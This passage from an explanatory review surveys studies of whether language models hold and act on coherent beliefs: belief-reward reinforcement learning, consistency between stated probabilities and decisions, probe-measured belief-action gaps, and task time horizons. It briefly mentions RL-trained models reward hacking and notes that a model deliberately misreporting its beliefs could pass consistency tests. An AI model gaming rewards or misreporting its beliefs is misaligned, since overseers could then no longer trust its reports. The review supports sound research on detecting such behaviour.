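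Sin and colleagues trained three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on seven games called HiddenGames. They tested the models on new rounds of these games and on two benchmarks not used in training, Pro-Worlds and RoboQuest. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a large picture and then chooses between eight or ten answers. RoboQuest consists of household tasks in simulated kitchens, such as weighing parcels to find the odd one out. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older algorithm than GRPO and uses a separate network to estimate future reward.

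| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds (not in training) | RoboQuest (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 17.4% | 34.7% |
| None, with belief line | 28.8% | 20.9% | 38.4% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 26.8% | 15.1% | 32.0% |
| PPO, outcome reward | 24.4% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO, outcome reward and judged beliefs | 30.9% | 20.4% | 49.1% |
| RLVB | 38.6% | 30.2% | 59.3% |

Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, RLVB raised accuracy by 17.1 points over the untrained models, while GRPO with the outcome reward lowered it by 1.0 points and PPO lowered it by 5.1. Some of the RLVB gain may come from writing the belief line, which alone raised the accuracy of untrained models by 3.8 points. Compared with untrained models that write the line, RLVB gained about 13 points.

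GRPO helped slightly on HiddenGames, so its overall decline came from the benchmarks not used in training. PPO's average depends heavily on one model, whose accuracy on RoboQuest fell by 27 points.

RLVB improved all three models on both benchmarks not used in training, by 12 to 15 points on Pro-Worlds and 14 to 33 points on RoboQuest. The models seem to have learned a general habit of searching for longer rather than a better way of choosing where to search, since each step added about as much evidence as a step by an untrained model. On Pro-Worlds, the trained models remained far below the teacher, which solved every puzzle.

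Telling untrained models to check their evidence was much less effective. The test program already prompted every agent to do this before accepting an answer. The prompt raised untrained models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points on RoboQuest but changed it by less than 2 points on the other benchmarks.

### How the agents' beliefs changed

The clearest change was in how the agents used their beliefs. Sin and colleagues looked at turns where the evidence was insufficient and the belief line still named several answers. Untrained models that wrote a belief line gave a final answer on 3 to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and benchmark. After RLVB, models did so on 0.1 to 2.2%.

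On the three training games played with objects on a table, the agents' decisions followed their belief lines, whether the lines were right or wrong. When a line narrowed the possibilities to one, the agents answered on 78.6% of turns if the evidence was sufficient and on 78.5% if it was not. Their answers almost always matched the line. These results count against the explanation that the agents had learned to avoid early answers regardless of their belief lines.

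The models' beliefs did not become consistently more accurate. On HiddenGames, the share of lines naming exactly the answers still possible rose from 48% to 60% for one model, mainly because it wrote fewer unreadable lines, and fell by 3 to 6 percentage points for the other two. On Pro-Worlds, the share fell by 5 to 8 points for all three.

These averages slightly understate RLVB's benefit, because trained agents play for longer and reach later positions that untrained agents seldom see. In positions that both had reached and that still allowed several answers, the trained agents' lines were exact more often in all nine comparisons. In the table games, one model's share of exact lines rose from 46% to 85%. This is the best evidence in either study that rewarding actions can improve beliefs. The improvement makes sense because a turn that begins with "Possible: cup 4" is likely to end by naming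 cup 4, which the reward penalizes while cup 2 is still possible.

The improvement was mostly in caution. When the line narrowed to one answer, that answer was right no more often than before. On HiddenGames, answering with more evidence raised agents' accuracy by 26.7 points, while making more mistakes at the same level of evidence lowered it by 8.5 points. These figures exclude two of the seven games, which don't end in an answer. Agents also finished 19% of episodes without answering, up from 7% before training, mostly in Minesweeper.

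To find out whether rewarding beliefs directly would do better, the researchers trained one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with different parts of the reward.

| Reward | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with belief line | 24.5% | 18.2% | 34.0% |
| Belief line only | 24.6% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Action only | 35.3% | 23.9% | 55.5% |
| Both | 35.9% | 21.7% | 45.8% |

Rewarding only the belief line didn't improve accuracy on the training games, and it reduced accuracy on the other benchmarks. That run also dropped a rule that prevented training from reinforcing actions the teacher would reject, so the missing action reward may not explain the whole difference.

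Adding the belief reward to the action reward improved the beliefs. On HiddenGames, 57% of lines were exact, compared with 39% under the action reward alone. But the agent then became too ready to trust its beliefs. When its line named a single answer, the agent answered 98% of the time if the evidence supported only one answer and 95% of the time if the evidence still allowed several. Under the action reward alone, it answered 83% and 44% of the time, respectively.

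Other researchers have rewarded beliefs in training agents for longer tasks. *ABBEL* (2025) grades the agent's written summary of its beliefs, which the agent then has to use to choose its actions.

### Belief updates in twenty questions

In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), Auzina, Strüber and colleagues measured belief without asking the model to state it. They trained Qwen3 models to identify a secret word by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. After each answer, they calculated the probability b that the model would complete the phrase "Is the secret" with the secret word. The belief update on turn t is log b_t − log b_(t−1), so a rise from 0.001 to 0.004 counts as log 4, or about 1.39.

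After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model found 13.3% of the secret words. An outcome reward raised this to 24.4%, but the probability the model gave the secret word rose during a game at almost the same rate as before. Also rewarding each increase in that probability raised success to 33.7% and made the probability rise faster. The success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 10.0% to 16.5% with the outcome reward and to 24.8% with both rewards, but its belief updates didn't visibly change in either case.

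This is further evidence that rewarding outcomes can improve performance without much change in measured beliefs, but it provides little evidence about coherence. The measure tracks only the probability of the correct word and doesn't compare it with what the answers justify. It also can't separate asking better questions from learning more from the same answers, since either makes the probability rise faster. The reward doesn't favour steady updating either, because it ignores decreases. A probability that goes from 0.01 to 0.02, back to 0.01 and up to 0.02 again gets twice the reward of one that rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and stays there.

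*Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* uses the same game but controls for the quality of the questions. It finds that Qwen3 models have difficulty updating their beliefs even when the questions are good, and that fine-tuning teaches them to update coherently. It also finds that measuring beliefs can reveal when an RL-trained model is reward hacking, or earning reward in a way its developers didn't intend.

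### What the long-task argument can answer

A defender of the long-task argument can point out that the experiment by Sun and colleagues has no long tasks. Each example calls for one decision, so no later step depends on an earlier belief. The decision reward also never required the model to state a probability, so there was little reason for stated probabilities to improve. In the experiment by Sin and colleagues, the agent wrote its belief just before acting and saw it again on the next turn. That setup is closer to the one in the argument, and beliefs did improve at comparable positions.

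But the RLVB reward came from an exact posterior, which developers can't calculate for most real tasks. The agents trained on outcomes alone didn't write belief lines, so the study doesn't show whether an ordinary outcome reward would have improved their beliefs. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* that as agents work on a problem, their beliefs often drift away from its true state.

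The defender can also blame weak models and short training. All the trained models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and in both main studies the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. Sin and colleagues stopped after at most 50 updates. By then, 19 to 53% of the groups of attempts that GRPO compared contained no successful attempt, so the model learned nothing from them.

In principle, the outcome reward favours patience in the cups game, since an agent that lifts another cup and sees correctly what is underneath wins almost every time. But the models often misread what they saw. After RLVB, two of them were right on only 52 to 56% of their answers in the table games even when the evidence was sufficient, while the third was right on 87%. An agent that misreads the evidence gains little by collecting more of it. Training on the outcome reward with GRPO raised the third model's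 accuracy on HiddenGames by 6 points, compared with less than half a point for the others. This fits the idea that more capable models learn better habits from outcome rewards, although three models are too few to establish it.

The argument that longer training would have changed the outcome is less convincing for Sun and colleagues' results, because they checked that each run had levelled off. They also varied the penalties across nine thresholds, which Nayebi's result about lotteries suggests should have helped.

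Some of the measured improvement in beliefs may be specific to the tests. In the synthetic task, the correct probability depended only on how many of the five features were present, but the prompt didn't mention this rule. When Sun and colleagues rescored a range of existing models using only past cases that matched the new one exactly, average regret fell by 25%, which suggests that some models had made a different but reasonable assumption about the data. The belief reward may have taught Qwen the unstated rule rather than a better way of weighing evidence.

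The defender's last reply is that a model's stated beliefs are a poor guide to the ones it acts on, which is plausible given the models' success with the option to defer. But a model that acts on one probability of hail and reports another has two conflicting estimates of the same thing. Training that corrects only the estimate behind the action makes the agent more competent but may make its beliefs less coherent. Sun and colleagues propose using probes to look for beliefs that a model holds but doesn't report, which would help show whether this happened.

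## Whether current models act on what they believe

The models in those training experiments were small, so larger ones may not show the same mismatch between the probabilities they report and the ones they act on. Researchers have tested finished models for this mismatch by collecting their stated probabilities and their decisions about the same cases, then checking whether the two are consistent.

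### One belief behind many answers

In the broadest test, Smolin and Wilder tried to predict a model's answers to 16 questions about a case from a single hidden number. Nine models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two versions of a survey experiment produced the higher average response. Three of the 16 questions asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

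The hidden number z lies between 0 and 1 and represents the model's degree of belief. The method has three steps:

1. On a set of training cases, fit a curve for each question that gives the chance of each answer at every value of z.
2. For a new case, work out which values of z best explain one group of answers, for instance the three about likelihood.
3. Use those values to predict the other group, here the thirteen decisions, and compare the predictions with what the model chose.

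For a yes-or-no decision, the curve is

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z),

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) and β is positive. With α = 5.5 and β = 4, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when z is about 0.2, and it says yes 98% of the time when z is 0.4. With α = 1.4 and β = 1, the threshold is the same, but the model says yes only 73% of the time at 0.4. Its decisions then follow its belief more loosely.

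For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. They also explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers (an R² of 0.6 to 0.9). Less capable models answered yes more often as z rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy. Neither a second hidden number for each case nor more flexible curves improved the predictions.

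A model could score well without much of a belief by applying one crude rule to every question, such as screening everyone over 60 and quoting a higher probability for them. But Smolin and Wilder also had two of the models write out their reasoning about a case several times, and asked all 16 questions after each version. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. The hidden number therefore captures something about the model's current view of the case, as well as the facts in the prompt.

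For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This weakens the claim that stated beliefs are a poor guide to the beliefs a model acts on, at least for strong models making one decision at a time.

### Whether decisions follow the stakes

A predictable model may still act badly on its beliefs. If a doctor asks a model to screen patients whose risk is at least 20%, and it only screens those whose risk is at least 50%, an observer can predict its decisions perfectly even though they don't follow the doctor's request. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the threshold in each fitted curve with the one in the instructions.

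The researchers worded equivalent stakes in three ways. For example, a threshold of 33.3% is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as an unnecessary test, or to a bet that gains 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise. Of three models they compared in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models were more cautious when the stakes were worded as a bet, but this and other effects of wording almost disappeared in the strongest models.

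For the strongest models, curves fitted on two of the three wordings or domains also predicted the third, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.8. The predictions became much less accurate for weaker models.

The gap between strong and weak models may be larger than these results suggest, because the analysis left out any case where a model gave an unreadable answer to one of the 16 questions. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and none for GPT-5.6 Terra.

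### Bets, searches and challenges

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports three tests in which older models did much worse. The seven models tested included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models.

In the first test, models gave probabilities for questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then bet on the same questions at odds implied by the site's forecasts. If a model's probability for an event is 60% and the Metaculus forecast is 30%, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs $0.30 but is worth $0.60 by the model's estimate, so the model should bet on the event. Each model chose the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the other side more than half the time.

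Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, since GPT-4o and both Gemini models made exactly the right bets on a fair coin. The bets weren't random either, because the models still mostly bet on the same sides when the researchers changed the payoff they were supposed to maximise.

The odds are evidence about the event, and the models hadn't seen them when they stated their probabilities. But if a model's estimate moves from 60% partway towards the market's 30%, say to 40%, it should still bet on the event. Learning from the odds would therefore explain smaller bets, but not bets on the wrong side. Smolin and Wilder's bets avoid this complication because their payoffs contain no information about the patient.

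In the second test, models answered trivia questions with the option of using a search tool they were told was reliable. A consistent model would search more often when it was less confident. For most models, confidence and searching were only moderately related, and for some combinations of model and confidence measure there was almost no relationship. In the third test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models should back down more readily on answers they are unsure of, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best. The Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

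Pal and colleagues also found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate or perform better on the task, but were only slightly better calibrated. Across eight combinations of test and confidence measure, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with accuracy or performance and 0.17 with calibration. The individual correlations with performance ranged from 0.11 to 0.79, and all are imprecise because there were only seven models. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a well-calibrated model will act on its probabilities.

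The researchers accept that their confidence measures may have missed the belief the models acted on. They also think it plausible that the models had no fixed belief to measure. Some of the inconsistency depended on the prompt. Asking three open models to state their confidence after answering made them more consistent when challenged. The gain was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 when the researchers measured confidence by sampling repeated answers, but only 0.01 when they measured it from token probabilities.

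*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure in deciding whether to answer. Models' stated confidence was often informative, but they kept answering even when the penalties for wrong answers were high. They would have lost much less by following a simple rule based on their stated confidence.

### When a decision reveals more than a probability

When a model's bet doesn't match its stated belief, the reason could always be that the model values money or risk in an unusual way. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with two tests that require no assumptions about what the model values.

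The first test checks whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information it has about a case. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. In separate conversations, it diagnoses 50 of the 100 as ill. If 20 of those 50 have the disease, compared with 10 of the other 50, the diagnoses draw on information that the stated probability leaves out.

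Knowing the diagnosis also improves an observer's predictions. Predicting 30% for everyone in this example gives an average squared error of 0.21. Predicting 40% for the patients diagnosed as ill and 20% for the rest lowers the error to 0.20, an improvement of about 5%.

The researchers ran this test on four medical tasks with 200 cases each. The models could diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, or defer. The table shows how much the decision improved predictions of the true condition. Negative numbers mean the predictions got worse.

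| Model | Heart disease | Crying infant | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

A more sensitive statistical test showed that the stated probability left out some information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Yamin and colleagues describe the gaps as small for the strongest models, which is true on average, but DeepSeek-R1 had a larger gap than Llama on the heart disease task.

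Random variation in a model's beliefs may account for part of the gap. If a model's probability for the same patient ranges from 20% to 40% between conversations, a decision from another conversation provides a second noisy estimate of its belief. Two noisy estimates predict the truth better than one, even if the model always acts on its current belief. Smolin and Wilder found that beliefs vary with the reasoning, which makes this explanation likely.

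The second test checks whether the model moves towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill as the stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed. Six were consistent with the rule but inconclusive, and Llama violated it on fever. Both tests are necessary, because a model that stated random probabilities and made random diagnoses would pass the first. Passing both means only that a near-rational agent with the stated beliefs could have behaved the same way. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

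### Acting consistently on incoherent beliefs

Beliefs that guide actions can still contradict one another. Yamin and colleagues also ran a test like Potash's, comparing a model's overall probability of a disease with the probability implied by its answers about separate groups of patients. The gap was usually much larger than for a simple statistical model trained on real outcomes. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

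Agreement between beliefs and actions doesn't guarantee coherence over time either. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compares the beliefs that five models expressed in their reasoning with the beliefs implied by their choices. Across 13,484 pieces of reasoning, the two correlated at 0.76. Both shifted too much in response to new evidence, and to the same degree, so the models acted on their beliefs fairly consistently but updated them badly.

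*Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of games with hidden information, similarly points out that a model can act consistently on badly calibrated probabilities or fail to act on well-calibrated ones. The long-task argument depends on training improving several of these properties together, but these results suggest that improving one doesn't necessarily improve the others.

### The belief-action gap in a grid world

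*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated beliefs from a model's internal activations rather than from outputs such as stated probabilities or diagnoses. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b navigated a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The data covered 3,194 decisions, and the model saw the whole maze each time.

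The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, the probes gave a probability q(s) to every possible state s. The researchers also estimated how much the model valued each state, g(s), by fitting values to its own choices. If action a leads from state s to state T(s, a), the belief-action gap is

R = max_a′ E_q[g(T(s, a′))] − E_q[g(T(s, a))].

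The first term is the expected value of the best action given the belief, and the second is the expected value of the action the model took. Suppose the probes give an 80% probability that the agent is in cell A and 20% that it is in cell B. Going up leads to a state worth 2 from A and 0 from B, so its expected value is 1.6. Going right leads to a state worth 1 from A and 3 from B, so its expected value is 1.4. If the model goes right, the gap is 0.2.

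An agent that knew which cell it was in would go up from A and right from B, for an average value of 2.2. This is 0.6 more than the best action under uncertainty is worth. Adding that 0.6 to the gap gives the expected regret, which is 0.8 for the model that went right.

Okcu and colleagues compared the model's choice before any reasoning with its choice afterwards. The table also gives results for states that the probes hadn't seen in training.

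| Measure | All decisions, before | All decisions, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Uncertainty of the belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

The gap fell by 43% across all decisions, although the belief became less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made actions fit beliefs better without giving the model a sharper picture of the maze.

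But greater uncertainty can reduce the gap by itself, because spreading belief over more states brings the expected values of the actions closer together. In the example, the same action, going right, would have a gap of 1 if the model were certain it was in cell A, compared with 0.2 when it was 80% sure. Expected regret doesn't have this problem, and it fell by only 15% over all decisions and 4% in new states.

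The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale. In new states with four possible actions, the values fitted before reasoning predicted only 29% of choices, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while those fitted afterwards predicted 45%. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of a modest improvement in consistency than of a 43% reduction in the gap.

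### Why readable information need not guide action

A probe shows that some pattern in a network's activations corresponds to a fact, but the rest of the network may not use that pattern to choose an action. Similarly, an engineer could work out a boiler's temperature from how far a pipe has expanded, even if the thermostat doesn't measure the pipe.

A model can also use information that a probe fails to find. In new states, the probes identified the agent's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning but only 13% after it. They read the last three tokens before the answer, where the model may represent its chosen move more strongly than the agent's position. The model can still use the maze in the prompt.

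Asking the model directly gave clearer examples of it not using information it had. In three decisions, gpt-oss-20b tried to walk into a wall, although it correctly reported in a separate query that the way was blocked. The researchers also tracked which action the model favoured as it reasoned, and its answers to six questions about the maze. The favoured action changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. Most changes in the favoured action therefore didn't come from correcting a mistake about the maze.

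To test whether information guides a model's action, researchers have to change the information and see whether the action changes. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct. The model switched to its second choice every time when the probability of its first choice had been below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability had been at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the model's first choice in only 9.6% of cases.

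Changing the activations directly had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular action produced that action 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random push. These edits targeted the model's preference for an action, and other edits might have worked, so the result doesn't show that the model ignored its beliefs about the maze.

Another experiment did change behaviour this way. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied when models decline to answer factual questions. They averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations over 25 questions where it was confident, then subtracted the average over 25 where it was not. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it made the model abstain more.

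The result is good evidence that something the researchers can read affects the decision, but it may not be confidence alone. They chose the 50 questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with the probability it gave to abstaining, so the difference may include a general inclination to answer. Kumaran and colleagues also analysed four models without changing any activations. In all four, confidence measured before the model had the option to abstain predicted whether it would abstain. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as those of the other explanations they tested.

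These models also used confidence thresholds when the instructions stated them. Penalties are harder to use because the model has to work out the threshold. This may explain why models can act on their confidence in one study but mostly fail to in another.

### Whether reinforcement learning made models more consistent

Smolin and Wilder's results don't establish that agentic training made recent models more coherent. The strongest models are the most consistent and have usually had the most RL, but stronger models also tend to be larger, learn from more and better data, go through more SFT and reason for longer before answering. Any of these could produce the same trend. The nine models include three sizes of Gemma 3, which makes it easier to examine the effect of size, but none appears both before and after RL.

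In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, GPT-5.5 reliably chose the action that a given probability implied when it reasoned first, but did so only 87 to 90% of the time without reasoning. More reasoning doesn't always make a clear difference, since GPT-5 had similar averages in its two settings.

RL often teaches models to reason for longer, so researchers have to decide whether to measure its total effect or its effect at a fixed reasoning length. Suppose a model acts on its stated beliefs 80% of the time before RL and 95% afterwards, with no limit on its reasoning length. If limiting it to its earlier reasoning length lowers the figure to 83%, 12 of the 15 points gained depend on longer reasoning. RL still caused the improvement, but a developer might have achieved much of it by prompting the original model to reason for longer.

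A direct comparison would start with four copies of one model after SFT. One would get no further training, and another would get RL on long tasks with an outcome reward. A third would learn to imitate successful attempts at the same tasks, which would separate the effect of reward from the effect of seeing the tasks. The fourth would get RL on short tasks that require the same knowledge. Researchers would repeat each training run several times and then ask every resulting model Smolin and Wilder's 16 questions, with the same limits on reasoning length.

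They would also have to measure accuracy, since a model can become more coherent just by learning more facts. Comparing copies at points in training where they are equally accurate would help separate gains in coherence from gains in accuracy.

If the long-task argument is right, the copy trained by RL on long tasks should be the most consistent, even when the copies match in accuracy and reasoning length, but if prediction shapes beliefs more directly, the copy that learned by imitation should be at least as consistent. In the closest existing comparison, by Han and colleagues, adding RL after SFT made two models' answers agree less often with their written reasoning. That test didn't measure probabilities, but its result is a reason not to assume that the greater consistency of stronger models comes from RL.

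## Whether coherence holds up as tasks grow longer

The clearest evidence for the long-task argument is that models now complete much longer tasks than they used to. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and finds that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

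### What a longer horizon implies

An agent can't complete tasks of this length if it often contradicts itself in ways that ruin the task and never repairs the damage. Suppose each step takes a person two minutes and has the same chance of a fatal error. A model with a horizon of 110 minutes, such as o3, then makes a fatal error on about 1.3% of steps, and a model with a horizon of 16 hours on about 0.14%. These figures are upper limits on the rate of fatal, unrepaired contradictions, because they include other kinds of fatal error. The limit fell by a factor of almost nine, but the rate of these contradictions may have fallen by less if o3 failed mainly because it lacked knowledge or skill.

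The figures don't measure contradictions that the agent catches in time or that never affect the result. They also don't show which stage of training caused the improvement, since newer models differ from o3 in both pretraining and RL.

METR based its original estimates of AI time horizons only on software engineering and research tasks, but AI abilities vary greatly between kinds of task (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR, 2025). METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks in January 2026, and the results generally stayed within the earlier margins of error. But METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

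The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to score them as successes or failures. He reports that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons for real work, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If he is right, models may also be less coherent in ordinary work than their benchmark results suggest.

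A time horizon also combines two kinds of failure. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve relating success to task length. A 50% success rate could mean that the model always completes half of the tasks and never the rest, or that it completes every task in half of its attempts.

### Errors that vary between attempts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference. They divided a model's error into a part that is the same in every attempt (squared bias) and a part that varies between attempts (variance). Error-incoherence is the share that varies:

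error-incoherence = total variance / (total squared bias + total variance),

where each total is a sum over a set of questions.

Suppose option A is correct on every question in a multiple-choice test, and three models each answer correctly 40% of the time. A wrong answer has a squared error of 2, because it puts a probability of 1 on the wrong option and 0 on the right one.

| How the model answers | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
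|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A on 40% of questions, always B on the rest | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 | 0% |
| On every question, A 40% of the time and B 60% | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| On every question, A 40% of the time and B, C and D 20% each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

The paper's main results use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much probability distributions differ, instead of squared error. Squared error and right-or-wrong scoring gave similar results.

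The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), questions about risky AI behaviour, and real software bugs from SWE-bench. They generally sampled at least 30 attempts per question. For the software bugs, they recorded which unit tests the model's code passed on each attempt, so code that failed the same tests every time had no variance.

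Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Questions that need more reasoning are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for their question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

Length itself may not cause the incoherence, since a model might reason for longer when it is already confused. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. They suggest that the larger budget lets a model backtrack and correct itself.

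Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard MMLU questions. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where bias shrank faster than variance. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Error-incoherence can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. Suppose the second model in the table improves from 40% to 90% accuracy and still chooses B whenever it is wrong. Its variance falls from 0.48 to 0.18, but its squared bias falls further, from 0.72 to 0.02, so its error-incoherence rises from 40% to 90%. Models can therefore complete longer tasks while variance accounts for a larger share of their remaining error.

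Averaging several answers reduces this variation. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. Agents can seldom do this with actions, because an agent that has deleted a file can't go back and try again.

In the paper's one training experiment, networks learned to imitate the steps of a simple algorithm that searches for a function's lowest point, then had to continue from their own previous steps. Error-incoherence rose as they continued, and as network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The networks had learned only from correct examples, not from the results of their own mistakes. These results fit the claim that prediction alone doesn't teach an agent to stay on course, but the researchers didn't train any networks with RL for comparison.

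### Variation and contradiction

A model can have high error-incoherence without contradicting itself. Suppose an agent repairing a server concludes in half of its attempts that a configuration file is gone and restores it, and in the other half concludes that the file is there and carries on. Each attempt is internally consistent, but the results vary. An agent that deleted the file at step 3 and tried to load it at step 40 in every attempt would contradict itself each time, yet its error-incoherence would be zero.

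The squared bias can also be misleading. A model that gives 60% to A and 40% to B in every attempt may be coherent and well calibrated, but the method counts all of its remaining error as bias.

The two problems may still have a common cause. Smolin and Wilder found that chance differences in reasoning can change a belief between attempts, and such differences could also change it between step 3 and step 40 of the same attempt.

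Published criticism of the paper concerns its underlying theory that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. Part of the evidence for this theory is a survey in which one group ranked AI models, humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Critics say the survey's questions did not separate having one fixed goal from not undermining oneself. A thermostat has a simpler goal than Google, but an agent can have many complicated goals without working against itself.

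One critic distinguishes "absolute coherence", the ability to combine many steps into a result, from "relative coherence", how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could. A student who memorises theorems without connecting them to anything else can solve more problems but becomes less coherent in the relative sense. Another critic answers that solving new problems through long chains of steps requires absolute coherence, and that this is what AI developers are trying to produce. Agreement among all of a model's beliefs is closer to relative coherence, so it might not improve even as models complete longer tasks.

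The study can't compare RL with pretraining because every language model it tested was a finished reasoning model, with no version from before RL. High error-incoherence in a finished model shows that RL didn't remove the variation, but RL may still have reduced it. The models are also older than the ones with the longest horizons.

### Beliefs that shift during a task

Tests that follow a model through a single episode come closer to measuring coherence over time. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* uses its game of twenty questions to check whether the model keeps the same secret choice. After each answer, the researchers copy the conversation and ask the model in the copy which of ten candidates it chose, so the question doesn't affect the game. The choice changed on 11 to 100% of turns, depending on the model and on whether the candidates were numbers or named objects.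 It changed at least once in nearly every game.

Models sometimes changed their choice without giving contradictory answers. GPT-4o's secret number changed on 43% of turns, but another model checked its answers and found no contradictions.

The conversation doesn't record the model's choice of number, so the model may never have made one. Suppose the answers so far rule out all but three numbers. A player who gives each of them a probability of 1/3 has coherent beliefs, but the test counts naming different numbers on different turns as drift. The paper also reports that the choice shifts unless the conversation states it. The result is therefore better evidence that models rely on written text for memory than that they hold contradictory beliefs.

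Versions of the models that reason before answering, which have usually had more RL, were no more stable overall. Their choices changed more often in three of six comparisons and less often in the other three.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the number game. Penalising the model for changing its first choice reduced changes from 37% to 14% of turns, but every game still contained contradictory answers. Training it instead to imitate recorded statements of the choice reduced the share of games with contradictory answers from 100% to 14%, but the choice still changed on 32% of turns. Keeping one belief stable and giving answers that agree were apparently separate skills for this model.

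*Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2027) found that differences in a model's beliefs across harnesses did not grow steadily with the number of updates. A harness is the software that shows an agent its surroundings and carries out its commands. One model did the same small coding tasks through six harnesses, including one that blocked risky commands. It then forecast how its beliefs about the task would develop over as many as 20 updates, without taking any further actions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average disagreement between the plain harness and the others was 0.41 after one update, 0.45 after eight and 0.45 after 20, rising and falling in between.

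This is only weak evidence that beliefs stay stable over long tasks. About 0.30 of the initial 0.41 came from differences in constraints and recommended actions, which could hardly grow because they were already at or near their maximum. Disagreement between numerical forecasts rose from 0.04 to 0.13. The comparison is also between harnesses, so it doesn't show whether the model contradicted itself within any one of them.

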